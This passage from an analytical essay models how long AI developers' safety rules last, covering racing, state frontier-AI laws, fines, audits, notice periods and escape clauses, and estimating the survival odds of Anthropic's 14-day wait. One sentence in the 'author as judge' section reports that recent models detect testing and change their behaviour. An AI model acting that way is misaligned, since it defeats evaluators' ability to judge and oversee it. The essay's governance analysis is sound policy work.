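| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Restraint, but not unconditional racing |

In the middle range, a firm loses by slowing down alone. In one of their examples, the danger is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If it races, its future profits are worth 0.3448 for each unit of current profit. If it lets its rival catch up and the rival keeps racing, they are worth 0.3396. But if the rival also slows down after catching up, they are worth 0.370. Nobody has to enforce this restraint, because each firm slows down when it expects the other to do the same. A developer could use a published rule to show rivals what to expect of it.

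Secret progress makes restraint harder to sustain. With a constant danger of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, restraint can survive if, by the time a rival's response reaches the market, cheating has raised a developer's profits by no more than about 84%. With a danger of 0.6, the limit is 9%. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, the leader in this model never slows down.

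*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that trust between rivals matters too. In this earlier model, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with very high trust, two sensible firms almost certainly stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm that would quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait and stop second. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Such willingness makes restraint possible, but it isn't enough if each firm doubts the others.

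*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026) models release dates rather than speed. It assumes that AI systems become better and safer with development time, but that the first of two firms to release takes 70% of the market. Competing firms release at time 0.38, while the best date for society is 2.64. If both firms make credible pledges to wait, they can hold out until 2.40, the date a monopolist would choose, but pledges that are only talk have no effect.

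Qi assumes that credible pledges bind, much as the lapse rate is an assumption in the quasi-commitment model, but the market shares show how strong the temptation to break them would be. A firm that releases just before the agreed date gets 70% of the market instead of 50%, a gain of 40%. If the first firm's share is m, the gain is 2m − 1, so it is 10% when m is 55% and 80% when m is 90%. The release date of 0.38 is less convincing, because Qi has both firms release then, although under the model's payoffs one of them would do better to wait until 2.40 and accept the smaller share. Qi also treats Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge as directly confirming the theory, but a single revision with several plausible motives can't confirm much.

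*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers less hope. It argues that a catastrophe that would hurt both rivals cancels out when each compares leading with following, leaving only the fear that the other will get there first. This is persuasive if the catastrophe is about equally likely whoever leads. But if a firm can lower the risk by slowing down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, the risk doesn't cancel out.

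Rivals will usually shorten a rule's life, probably most when the developer is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice. An assessor should therefore estimate G separately for when the developer is ahead, level and behind. The estimate can be lower if the main rivals all believe the danger is high and can quickly see each other's internal progress.

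### From announcement to trigger

A central bank's promise begins to pay off in the quarter when the bank makes it. If the bank in the oil-shock illustration had a lapse rate of 6% a month, it would still get 84% of the gain from full commitment. At the same rate, only 0.94²⁴, or about 23%, of safety rules would survive for two years. (The figure is 24% if the risk runs continuously instead of in monthly steps.)

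The finding that short-lived promises achieve most of the gain does not apply to an AI developer's rule about dangerous models, because such a rule gives no direct protection until it is triggered. If it lapses before then, it provides none of that protection. To have a 75% chance of lasting two years, a rule can have at most about a 1.2% chance of lapsing each month, which means an average life of about seven years.

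| Lapse rate per month | Trigger after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 78% | 62% | 48% |
| 4% | 78% | 61% | 38% | 23% |
| 6% | 69% | 48% | 23% | 11% |
| 8% | 61% | 37% | 14% | 5% |

Nobody knows exactly when a trigger will arrive, which slightly raises the chance that a rule will last until then, because some triggers come early. If the trigger is equally likely to arrive in any month and takes two years on average, a rule with a 6% lapse rate has about a 40% chance of still being in force when it arrives. But the temptation to drop a rule tends to grow as its trigger approaches, so the figures in the table are probably too high for rules that will demand a lot of the developer.

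Slower progress could make a rule less likely to last until it applies. In Gan's scenario, a rule that applied only at the end would have a 33% chance of surviving the 18-month race but about a 1% chance of surviving the 69 months under a common rule. This assumes that the risk of a rule lapsing depends on how much time passes. If developers mostly revise their rules when they are about to release a model, slower progress would also mean fewer revisions. Comparing the dates of past revisions with release dates would give some idea of which assumption is closer to the truth.

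A developer can benefit from a pledge before the trigger occurs. Recruits and regulators may respond in the first month, so the developer can get most of its own benefit from a rule that has little chance of ever protecting anyone. The finding about short-lived promises may therefore hold for the developer's gains, though not for safety. The simplest correction is to estimate the date of the trigger, then the chance that the rule will be in force on that date.

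### The author as judge

Many central banks have a legal mandate, and a separate agency usually measures inflation. A bank that misses its target can make excuses, but it can't redefine the price index. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues find that society is much worse off when a central bank cannot commit than under inflation targeting.

A developer writes its rule, interprets it and usually decides whether it has complied. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability, which requires that outsiders can see what someone did, demand a justification and impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration meets all three requirements for medical devices that use AI. It reviews the devices before sale, has advisory committees discuss them, and can withdraw its authorisation. Rost classes AI labs'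 voluntary commitments as self-governance. Developers do publish some information, and outside reviewers can criticise it, but outsiders mostly can't impose consequences unless a law provides for them.

Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so even an independent judge with full access might be wrong about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

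Because outsiders can't always see whether a developer is still applying its rule, they should consider two lapse rates. Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each month of weakening a rule's text, and a further 2% chance of starting to read it so loosely that it no longer protects anyone. The protection then has a 23% chance of lasting two years, compared with 38% for the text. The 2% is invented, since nobody has measured the real rate, but leaving it out means assuming the rate is zero.

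Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. It is safer to keep the original wording and record how the developer applied it in each close case. If the developer resolved several close cases in a row in its own favor, that would be a reason to raise the second rate.

### Rules that go out of date

In the quasi-commitment model, everyone already knows how the economy works, so a new plan is never better informed than the old one. But AI developers learn quickly, and sometimes they learn that a rule was wrong or impossible to follow.

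*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a regulator that makes two promises about the most advanced AI: the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling, and no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30 months. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months even if the research used all the computing power.

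That looks achievable, though developing the model also needs computing power. But if safety research turns out half as productive as expected, the halvings take more than 34 months and the regulator has to drop one of its promises. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the regulator has to write the rules before finding out. A promise that lapses for this reason was impossible to keep, however determined its author was.

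Gan also observes that a rule fixes one outcome and shifts the uncertainty to another. A ceiling on risk limits the danger but lets the delay grow, while a rule that reserves a share of computing power for safety research fixes the dates but lets the risk vary. This difference helps forecast whether a rule will last. If bad news would lengthen a delay, the developer will come under pressure to rewrite the rule. If it would raise the risk instead, the rule may survive unchanged while protecting people less.

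As an AI developer learns more, an assessor should expect it to replace the numbers, test methods and definitions in its policy sooner than the purpose they serve. Anthropic replaced its three-month testing interval within about a year, but it still tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The assessor should check whether each replacement still serves the original purpose, because if it does, people who relied on that purpose have lost little.

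### Few triggers and permanent harm

A central bank makes similar decisions several times a year for decades. The public has many chances to learn how it behaves, and the bank always has future trust to protect. An AI developer may face only a few serious events that trigger its safety policy, and it may expect the AI race to end soon.

A reputation is worth much less when the race could end soon. In Chari and Kehoe's condition for keeping a promise, future trust is worth β/(1 − β) times its value in one period. With a discount factor β of 0.99 per quarter, that is 99 quarters of trust. If there is also a 10% chance each quarter that the race ends, because someone wins or a disaster happens, β is in effect 0.891 and the total falls to about 8 quarters. A temptation worth 20 quarters of trust would then be too strong to resist, though it would be easy to resist without that risk.

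Reputation also works by punishing a lapse after it happens. If a developer's lapse causes permanent harm, the punishment comes too late to undo it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models that punishment never comes, because a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

The part of C that depends on reputation should therefore shrink as a developer expects to face fewer future triggers. An average compliance rate is also the wrong measure when one lapse could do most of the harm. A developer could keep nine promises about minor risks, break the tenth when a model is dangerous, and still have a 90% compliance rate.

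### No price for credibility

A central bank can find out quickly when people begin to doubt it. It can survey households and firms about the inflation they expect, and it can infer investors' expectations from the gap in yield between ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with inflation. No comparable market exists for safety rules. The public has to guess at the lapse rate, and a developer may not notice that it is losing trust until good job candidates stop applying.

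A developer's share price is a poor substitute for a measure of how much people relied on a rule. The price would rise on news that the developer had dropped the rule if investors thought the rule was mainly a burden, and fall if they thought the lost trust mattered more. At best, it reflects shareholders' view of G minus C.

Better evidence comes from people who would lose something if they misjudged the developer. Safety staff decide whether to stay, large customers may ask for contract terms that cover a delayed model, and forecasters can estimate the probability that a rule will still be in force on a given date. Together, these sources provide much less information than a bond market does. The lack of a market price is a reason to widen the range around an estimate, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

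### What carries over, and what favours the developer

Central banks and AI developers both face time inconsistency, and both are more tempted to break a promise when keeping it requires a larger sacrifice. In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, the value of abandoning the plan is proportional to the depth of the recession the bank has promised. Similarly, a developer that has promised to delay a model by a year will be more tempted to break its promise than one that has promised a month's delay.

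In some ways a developer's promise is easier to keep than a central bank's. Public doubt makes a central bank's promise harder to keep, as it did with Chile's exchange-rate peg, but delaying a model sets a developer back by about the same amount whatever the public believed. The main exception is that rivals may race harder if they expect the developer to give in.

A developer's promises are also easier to check than the Federal Reserve's unpublished plans, at least on paper.

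The developer may also have a stronger reason to keep its promise. The disasters that safety rules are meant to prevent could destroy it, whereas a few extra points of inflation don't threaten a central bank's existence. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this shared danger can sustain restraint without a law or a regulator. Progress in safety research also helps. If g rises from ½ to ¾ in the example above, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant danger of 0.6, which used to allow either racing or restraint, is then too high for unconditional racing to last. If the danger instead grows gradually as capabilities get further ahead of safety, the cutoffs stay above zero, and a race remains possible at low levels of danger however fast safety research advances.

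## Making a rule costlier to revise, and when that is a mistake

The drafter of a safety rule can do little about the temptation to drop it (G), which depends on rivals, customers and the pace of research. The cost of revising it (C) is easier to change, because the drafter can add fines, procedures and people who are likely to notice. But a developer can escape a rule by rewriting it or by breaking it. Penalties for breaches may do nothing to prevent rewrites, and so far legislators have concentrated on breaches.

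### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and how it will update the framework. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

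New York and Illinois borrowed most of this wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which revises the state's RAISE Act, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a yearly independent audit, which no other state had mandated, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

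| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| After a material modification | New text and justification within 30 days | The same | The same |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
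| Protected reporting | For safety staff | No section on it | For safety staff |

California and Illinois do not forbid a developer to weaken its framework, and New York's rules on changing one have nearly identical wording. A developer could replace "we will halt training" with "we will consider our options" and stay within the law, as long as it published the new text and its reasons within a month. It could not lawfully keep the promise to halt on its website and ignore it. The framework must also cover all ten topics, but the laws set no minimum strictness for any of them.

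The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so a weaker rule could apply for nearly a month before outsiders can read it. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point, since it requires publication by the day a new version takes effect.

In the European Union, the duties fall on companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months, attach a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. These duties don't stop a signatory from weakening its framework either, but they give a regulator both versions within about a week.

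Of the three state laws, only California's could have led to a case by December 2026. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish yearly figures on the reports that developers' staff have made. Because the figures will be anonymous and aggregated, they may show how often staff complain but not whom they complain about.

### What a fine adds

Legislators reduced the fines before these laws took their final form. California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York cut its limits by the same proportion. They had been $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

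For the smallest company that these laws cover, $1 million is less than 18 hours of revenue, and for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, it is less than an hour. To see the effect on C, suppose the temptation to break a rule follows the exponential distribution used earlier, with a mean of $100 million. A $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would then lower the chance of a breach by about 1%, say from 37% to 36.6%. A $10 million fine would lower it by about 10%, and it would take a $69 million fine to halve the chance.

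The real effect could be smaller, because the state may not find out about a violation, or larger, because the fine applies per violation and the California law doesn't define how to count them. A lawsuit by the Attorney General would probably hurt a developer more than the fine.

California's ban on false statements may also matter more than the fine. Whenever a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to summarise its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A developer that had quietly broken its framework would then have to admit it, leave something out or lie, whereas without the law it could have said nothing.

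None of this makes a rule harder to rewrite, apart from the embarrassment of having to justify the change. A developer under pressure therefore has a new reason to rewrite a rule openly instead of quietly ignoring it. In the earlier example, a developer had a 4% monthly chance of weakening a rule's text and a 2% chance of starting to read it too loosely. If a law changed those chances to 5% and 1%, the protection would still have about a 23% chance of lasting two years, though people would be better informed about what they had lost.

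It also matters which document the law covers. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording on updates closely follows California's. On July 24, 2026, the company changed the automated-research threshold in that document to match the edit it had made to its Responsible Scaling Policy 16 days earlier. The legal duty evidently did not delay the edit. Zhu also found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance document from its portal, so readers couldn't check the company's published list of changes. A legislator could prevent this by requiring developers to keep old versions online.

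Zhu's figures show no sign that California's requirement that developers justify changes has made revisions easier to follow. On the strict reading, developers' accounts did not identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in the five after. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but a large effect would probably have shown up.

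### Auditors and staff

The Illinois audit makes it more likely that someone will discover a breach. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

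If an audit raised the chance of discovering a breach from 10% to 50%, the expected fine would rise fivefold, as if the legislature had raised the maximum from $1 million to $5 million. But an annual audit could come months after a developer releases a model it promised to hold back. The auditor also needs something definite to check. A promise to run tests every six months is easy to audit, while a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" mostly leaves the auditor to judge whether the developer's reasoning was sensible.

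Staff can notice a breach much sooner. California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee in California shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

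The protection has gaps. Late amendments in California removed contractors from it, according to the California Assembly analysis, although the state's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations. An employee who thinks management is reading a rule too loosely may also struggle to show a violation. Rewriting a rule is not a violation, but staff may still report a specific and substantial danger to the public, including one that a rewrite creates.

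### What a developer can add by itself

A developer can give an outside body a veto over changes to its framework, so that a rule lapses only if the developer wants to drop it and the body agrees. In the earlier example where C and the mean temptation are both 3, the lapse rate is 37% a quarter. If the body refused half of the developer's requests to drop the rule, the rate would fall to 18%. Ideally the body would refuse changes that come from temptation and accept corrections, but it needs expertise and access to internal evidence to tell them apart. A body that depends on the developer for its appointments or budget may refuse very little.

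The veto also has to cover changes to the veto, or the developer can abolish it and then change the rule. It doesn't stop the developer from interpreting the rule loosely unless the outside body also decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

A notice period reduces G as well as raising C. Suppose a rule requires a six-month delay once a model reaches a threshold, and every weakening takes effect three months after the developer announces it. A developer that waits until the model reaches the threshold to announce a change saves only three months of delay. If the notice period were six months, the developer would save nothing. Notice also raises C because recruits can look elsewhere and legislators can start work before the old rule expires.

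Developers can often see a trigger coming and give notice early, which weakens a notice period. Anthropic discussed dropping its pause pledge for about a year before doing so, and could have given notice at any point. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would be harder to get around, but it could keep a developer following a bad rule for two years. One compromise is to let developers strengthen a rule immediately but make them wait before weakening it. Someone then has to decide whether a change strengthens or weakens the rule, and 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu coded did both. The safest approach is to delay any change that includes a weakening.

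Developers can also use contracts. A supply agreement could entitle a customer to compensation if the developer released a model without certain safeguards, or an employment contract could let safety staff leave with their unvested shares if the company weakened a named rule. This adds a definite sum to C, and the other party has an interest in collecting it. But the parties can waive the clause by agreement, and a customer waiting for a new model might gladly do so. Staff who joined because of the rule seem more likely to hold the developer to it.

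California's law may give some of these private devices legal force. It requires a developer to describe in its framework how it will revise the framework, and to comply with what the framework says. If the developer has promised a veto or a notice period in the framework, skipping that step would appear to be a violation, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million.

### Listing every change

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. California requires a reason for the revision, and the EU code calls for an explanation of how and why the framework changed. Neither requires developers to list every changed commitment, so a general statement about themes can satisfy either.

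Anthropic's 2024 rewrite illustrates the difference. In 2023 the company had promised to pause or delay whenever its safeguards fell behind. The 2024 text still provided for a pause in some cases, but if a model needed stricter safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic now promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and two executives could approve substitute measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Under the proposal, the company would have had to publish an entry recording that interim measures had replaced the pause or delay when safeguards weren't ready, and that this made the policy weaker.

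A redline helps, though not as much as a list. In Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked 15 passages. Six were editorial, and the other nine amounted to five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries missed two of the five. The redline showed those two, but Anthropic did not state their direction anywhere. Zhu would accept a redline as meeting the duty, but warns that a developer could mark every edit without flagging any that mattered. A drafter would do better to require both a redline and a list.

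This device raises the part of C that comes from lost trust. Suppose a developer would lose 3 if everyone noticed that it had weakened a rule, but it identifies only 30% of weakenings in its own account. Its expected loss is then 0.9. With a mean temptation of 1, the lapse rate is 41% a quarter, compared with 5% if everyone always noticed. Near a trigger, where the mean temptation is 3, the rates are 74% and 37%. The real difference is probably smaller, because specialists already compare the texts themselves. A list also wouldn't help when the developer ignores a rule that is still in the document.

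The main difficulty is deciding which changes count as material. California's law doesn't define "material", so a developer can decide that a change is too small to report. Zhu's six tests (scope, threshold, actor, strength, disclosure and consequence) could serve as a definition. New York might be able to adopt a similar definition without a new statute, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state's financial regulator as having broad authority to make rules under the RAISE Act.

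### The case against binding too tightly

Each of these devices also makes it harder to correct a mistake. Economists study this problem as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) models a government that is tempted to overspend but also knows things about the country's needs that nobody could write into a rule beforehand. Society could fix spending in advance if the government had no private knowledge, or leave the choice to the government if it had no temptation to overspend, but when both are present, no rule produces the right spending in every case.

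The government in this model is tempted because it is biased towards the present, like the smoker, whether or not others have relied on a promise. But a developer is in a similar position, because it usually knows more about its models than anyone else and has reasons to misuse that knowledge.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos worked out the best rule in 2006 for a society that can enforce any limit it likes. Under certain assumptions about how needs vary, the government should choose freely up to a fixed deficit limit and never go beyond it. A similar rule for a developer would set a minimum amount of caution. Suppose the right length of testing for a new model is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 15 weeks. Only the developer knows the right length, and it always prefers to test for two weeks less. Measure the harm by the square of the error in weeks:

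| Rule | Average harm |
|---|---|
| The developer chooses freely | 4.0 |
| Every model gets 10 weeks | 8.3 |
| Every model gets at least 7 weeks, and the developer chooses beyond that | 2.9 |

The rigid rule does worse than no rule, because it stops the developer from using what it knows. But if the developer wanted to cut more than about 2.9 weeks, the rigid rule would be better than no rule. If it wanted to cut five weeks or more, the best minimum would be the same as the rigid rule. A drafter who trusts the developer's motives less should therefore allow less flexibility.

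#### When penalties are limited

That result assumes perfect enforcement. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, instead let the government do as it likes, subject to a penalty. The penalty is capped, and it hurts society as well as the government, as a loss of confidence in a country's debt would. They prove that the government should then face either no penalty or the harshest one available.

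Suppose, for example, that breaking a rule causes a net harm of 12, the temptation to break it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, and the largest possible penalty is 10.

| Penalty | Chance of a breach | Expected harm if the penalty hurts the public equally | Expected harm if the penalty only moves money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 75% | 12.75 | 9 |
| 10 | 50% | 11 | 6 |

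If the penalty also hurts the public, a half-size penalty is the worst choice, because most breaches still happen and the public suffers from the penalty too. The last column is different because a fine mainly moves money from the developer to the state. Halac and Yared note that intermediate penalties can be best when only the offender bears them, provided they can be large enough. So the all-or-nothing result is a reason against weak bans on useful models, but not against the three states' practice of scaling fines to the severity of a violation. The more serious problem with those fines is their low maximum.

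When penalties are weak, the best deficit limit is looser than it would be under perfect enforcement. Some breaches may even occur under the best design, if the shocks that cause them are rare. Halac and Yared cite International Monetary Fund data showing that governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time. A broken safety rule is therefore not always evidence of bad drafting. A drafter who obtains stronger penalties should also tighten the rule, because the penalties will lead more developers to follow it.

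#### A rigid rule against an escape clause

Suppose a safety rule requires a six-month pause whenever a model reaches a threshold. Four times out of five, the pause leaves the public better off by 10. One time in five it does harm of 30, perhaps because attackers already have a similar model and the new one would have helped defenders. If the developer always pauses, the average benefit is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

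If the developer uses an escape clause only when a pause would do harm, the average benefit rises to 8. If it also misuses the clause in a share m of the cases where it should pause, the benefit is 8(1 − m). The clause is better than the rigid rule unless the developer misuses it in more than 75% of those cases. If a mistaken pause does harm of only 10, the rigid rule has an average benefit of 6, and the clause is better only if misuse stays below 25%.

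A drafter can reduce misuse by making the clause hard to invoke. Halac and Yared note that their best rule resembles an escape clause with burdensome consequences, and give the Swiss limit on public debt as a real example. A developer might have to publish its evidence, submit to an outside review and restore the safeguard by a fixed date. These conditions should be easy to meet when invoking the clause would benefit the public, but burdensome when the developer only wants to release a model sooner.

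In the 2014 model, if each year's needs are unrelated to the last, a rule that the government may rewrite every year before learning its needs works as well as a permanent one. This would suggest letting developers revise rules freely while no trigger is in sight and restricting changes once one is near. But dangerous capabilities persist, so a developer that has seen this year's model knows a good deal about next year's. Halac and Yared find that when needs persist, a rule set at the outset does better than one the government keeps rewriting. The fixed rule can discourage overspending today through the threat of excessively lax rules tomorrow, but the same threat can leave the government with as much debt as it can carry.

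#### Will developers publish weaker rules?

In the 2022 model, society writes the rule, so harsher penalties go with a stricter limit. But AI developers write their own rules, so a harsher penalty gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a precise safety pledge is worth 8 to a developer in recruits and goodwill, while a vague one is worth 5 and is almost impossible to break. The developer sees a 20% chance that it will have to abandon the precise pledge. If the penalty for abandoning it is C, the precise pledge is worth 8 − 0.2C. Raising C makes that pledge more durable until C reaches 15, above which the developer publishes the vague one instead.

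There is some evidence that developers respond to the law in this way. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve, which it described in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft appears to have loosened a voluntary promise to match the legal minimum. In xAI's framework of December 2025, one condition for release was that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. By June 2026, xAI had replaced that number with general criteria for acceptable risk. Between those dates, California made it punishable to break a published framework, but xAI did not explain the change, so the law's role is a guess. Developers also have other reasons for becoming vaguer, since Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its thresholds in September 2025, before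 any of the three state laws took effect.

New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" leaves developers a little less room to be vague. A legislature that wanted to constrain developers further could write a few minimum rules into the statute itself, such as how often they must test their models or how much notice they must give before weakening a safeguard. Developers couldn't avoid those rules by promising less. But the legislature might get the details wrong, and a statute usually takes much longer to correct than a company's policy.

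## Three current commitments assessed step by step

In early December 2026, Anthropic was promising to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and to delay its work if it ever had a clear lead with a highly capable model. Together with five other companies, it had also promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. For each promise, the aim here is to estimate S, the chance that it will be at least as strong after 12 months:

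S = (1 − a)¹² × (1 − b)ⁿ

Here a is the monthly chance that the developer weakens the promise for reasons unrelated to a trigger, n is the number of triggers in the year, and b is the chance that the developer gives way at each one. As before, b = exp(−C/g), where C is how much the developer loses by revising the promise and g is the mean temptation. Most of the inputs are guesses, marked as such, so readers can substitute their own.

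### What Anthropic did in November, and what it promised

The 14-day wait was one of several measures that Anthropic's chief executive announced on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law on frontier AI and listed steps the company was taking to follow them voluntarily. Some of these steps had already begun:

| Measure | Done by November 30 | Still a promise |
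|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of the next model | Postponed from November | To wait until January, or longer if security and alignment aren't good enough |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused | To let safety measures catch up |
| Staff | Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work | To move more than 100 others, including several senior leaders |
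| Internal security | More than 18,000 issues found and fixed | To go on improving protection of the weights |
| Use of new models in capabilities research | Nothing yet | To wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier |

The left-hand entries come from news reports. The figure for security issues is from the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the staff moves are from Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), and the pause on releases is from Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

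Anthropic can't recover the weeks it has already given up, but it could drop the 14-day wait before ever observing it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over a rival.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that time Anthropic lost. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader, Archimedes, asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, RogerDearnaley, pointed to the staff moves. These are harder to dismiss, since a researcher who moves from pretraining to security stops making models more capable.

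Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85. The announcement may not explain the whole rise, because Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating all weekend.

Safety advocates were more critical. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement (using AI models to build more capable successors). A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He had also criticised the company for dropping its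 pause pledge.

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic currently values security more than six weeks of pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the company would keep a promise it had come to dislike, because no published rule required the delay and the company apparently wanted it.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic left itself room to change this promise. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental, and a company can end an experiment without breaking its word. Amodei writes that he hopes to "formalize" the voluntary steps over time, so they are not yet formal rules. The wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic presumably decides which ones do. Amodei has also said the wait may become longer, which would count here as the promise surviving.

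The audience includes recruits, customers, journalists and rivals. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates name a practice partly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

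Legislators are watching too, since Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait longer. Anthropic makes that proposal more believable by voluntarily keeping its own shorter wait. If Congress rejected the proposal, Anthropic would have less reason to keep waiting.

The trigger will probably occur several times a year. Suppose, as a guess, that Anthropic trains four models that advance the frontier in the next 12 months.

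The temptation each time is smaller than 14 days of progress, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If four successive models had contributed equally to the near-doubling of Anthropic's progress that METR measured, each would have made progress about 19% faster, so take 20% for the next one (guess). Researchers with the new model could then do 14 days' work in

14 / 1.2 = 11.7 days

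The wait therefore sets Anthropic back 2.3 days per model, or a little over nine days in a year with four such models. Even if a new model made research almost instantaneous, the delay could not exceed 14 days per model.

C is much harder to estimate. Dropping the wait would embarrass a newly listed company whose critics already distrust it, and METR's evaluators, who have been working inside Anthropic since the autumn, might notice a quiet breach. But the company has called the wait an experiment and announced it in an essay, so it may not need the Board's approval to end it. Suppose that dropping it would do as much harm as losing seven days of research (guess). C is then three times the mean temptation, and

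b = exp(−7/2.3) ≈ 5%

Waiting is harder when rivals are ahead. If one of the four models arrives while Anthropic is behind, and being behind doubles the temptation (both guesses), b rises to 22% for that model.

For a, the past record gives about 4% a month for a typical commitment in Anthropic's policy. That figure already includes changes made under temptation, so using all of it would count them twice. Half of it, 2%, is a reasonable guess for redesigns, changes of mind and a gradual narrowing of which models count. The result is

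0.98¹² × 0.95³ × 0.78 = 0.785 × 0.857 × 0.78 ≈ 52%

No further correction for distance is needed, since people don't have to wait years for the rule to apply. Changing one input at a time gives the following:

| Input | Central guess | Range tried | Chance of lasting 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from dropping the wait (C) | 7 days of research | 3.5 to 14 days | 19% to 74% |
| Models that arrive while Anthropic is behind | 1 of 4 | 4 to 0 | 29% to 64% |
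| Monthly chance of other changes (a) | 2% | 4% to 1% | 41% to 59% |
| Models that advance the frontier | 4 | 6 to 2 | 47% to 58% |

A fair range is therefore about 20% to 75%. The answer depends most on the ratio of C to the temptation, since halving C has the same effect as doubling what Anthropic loses from each wait.

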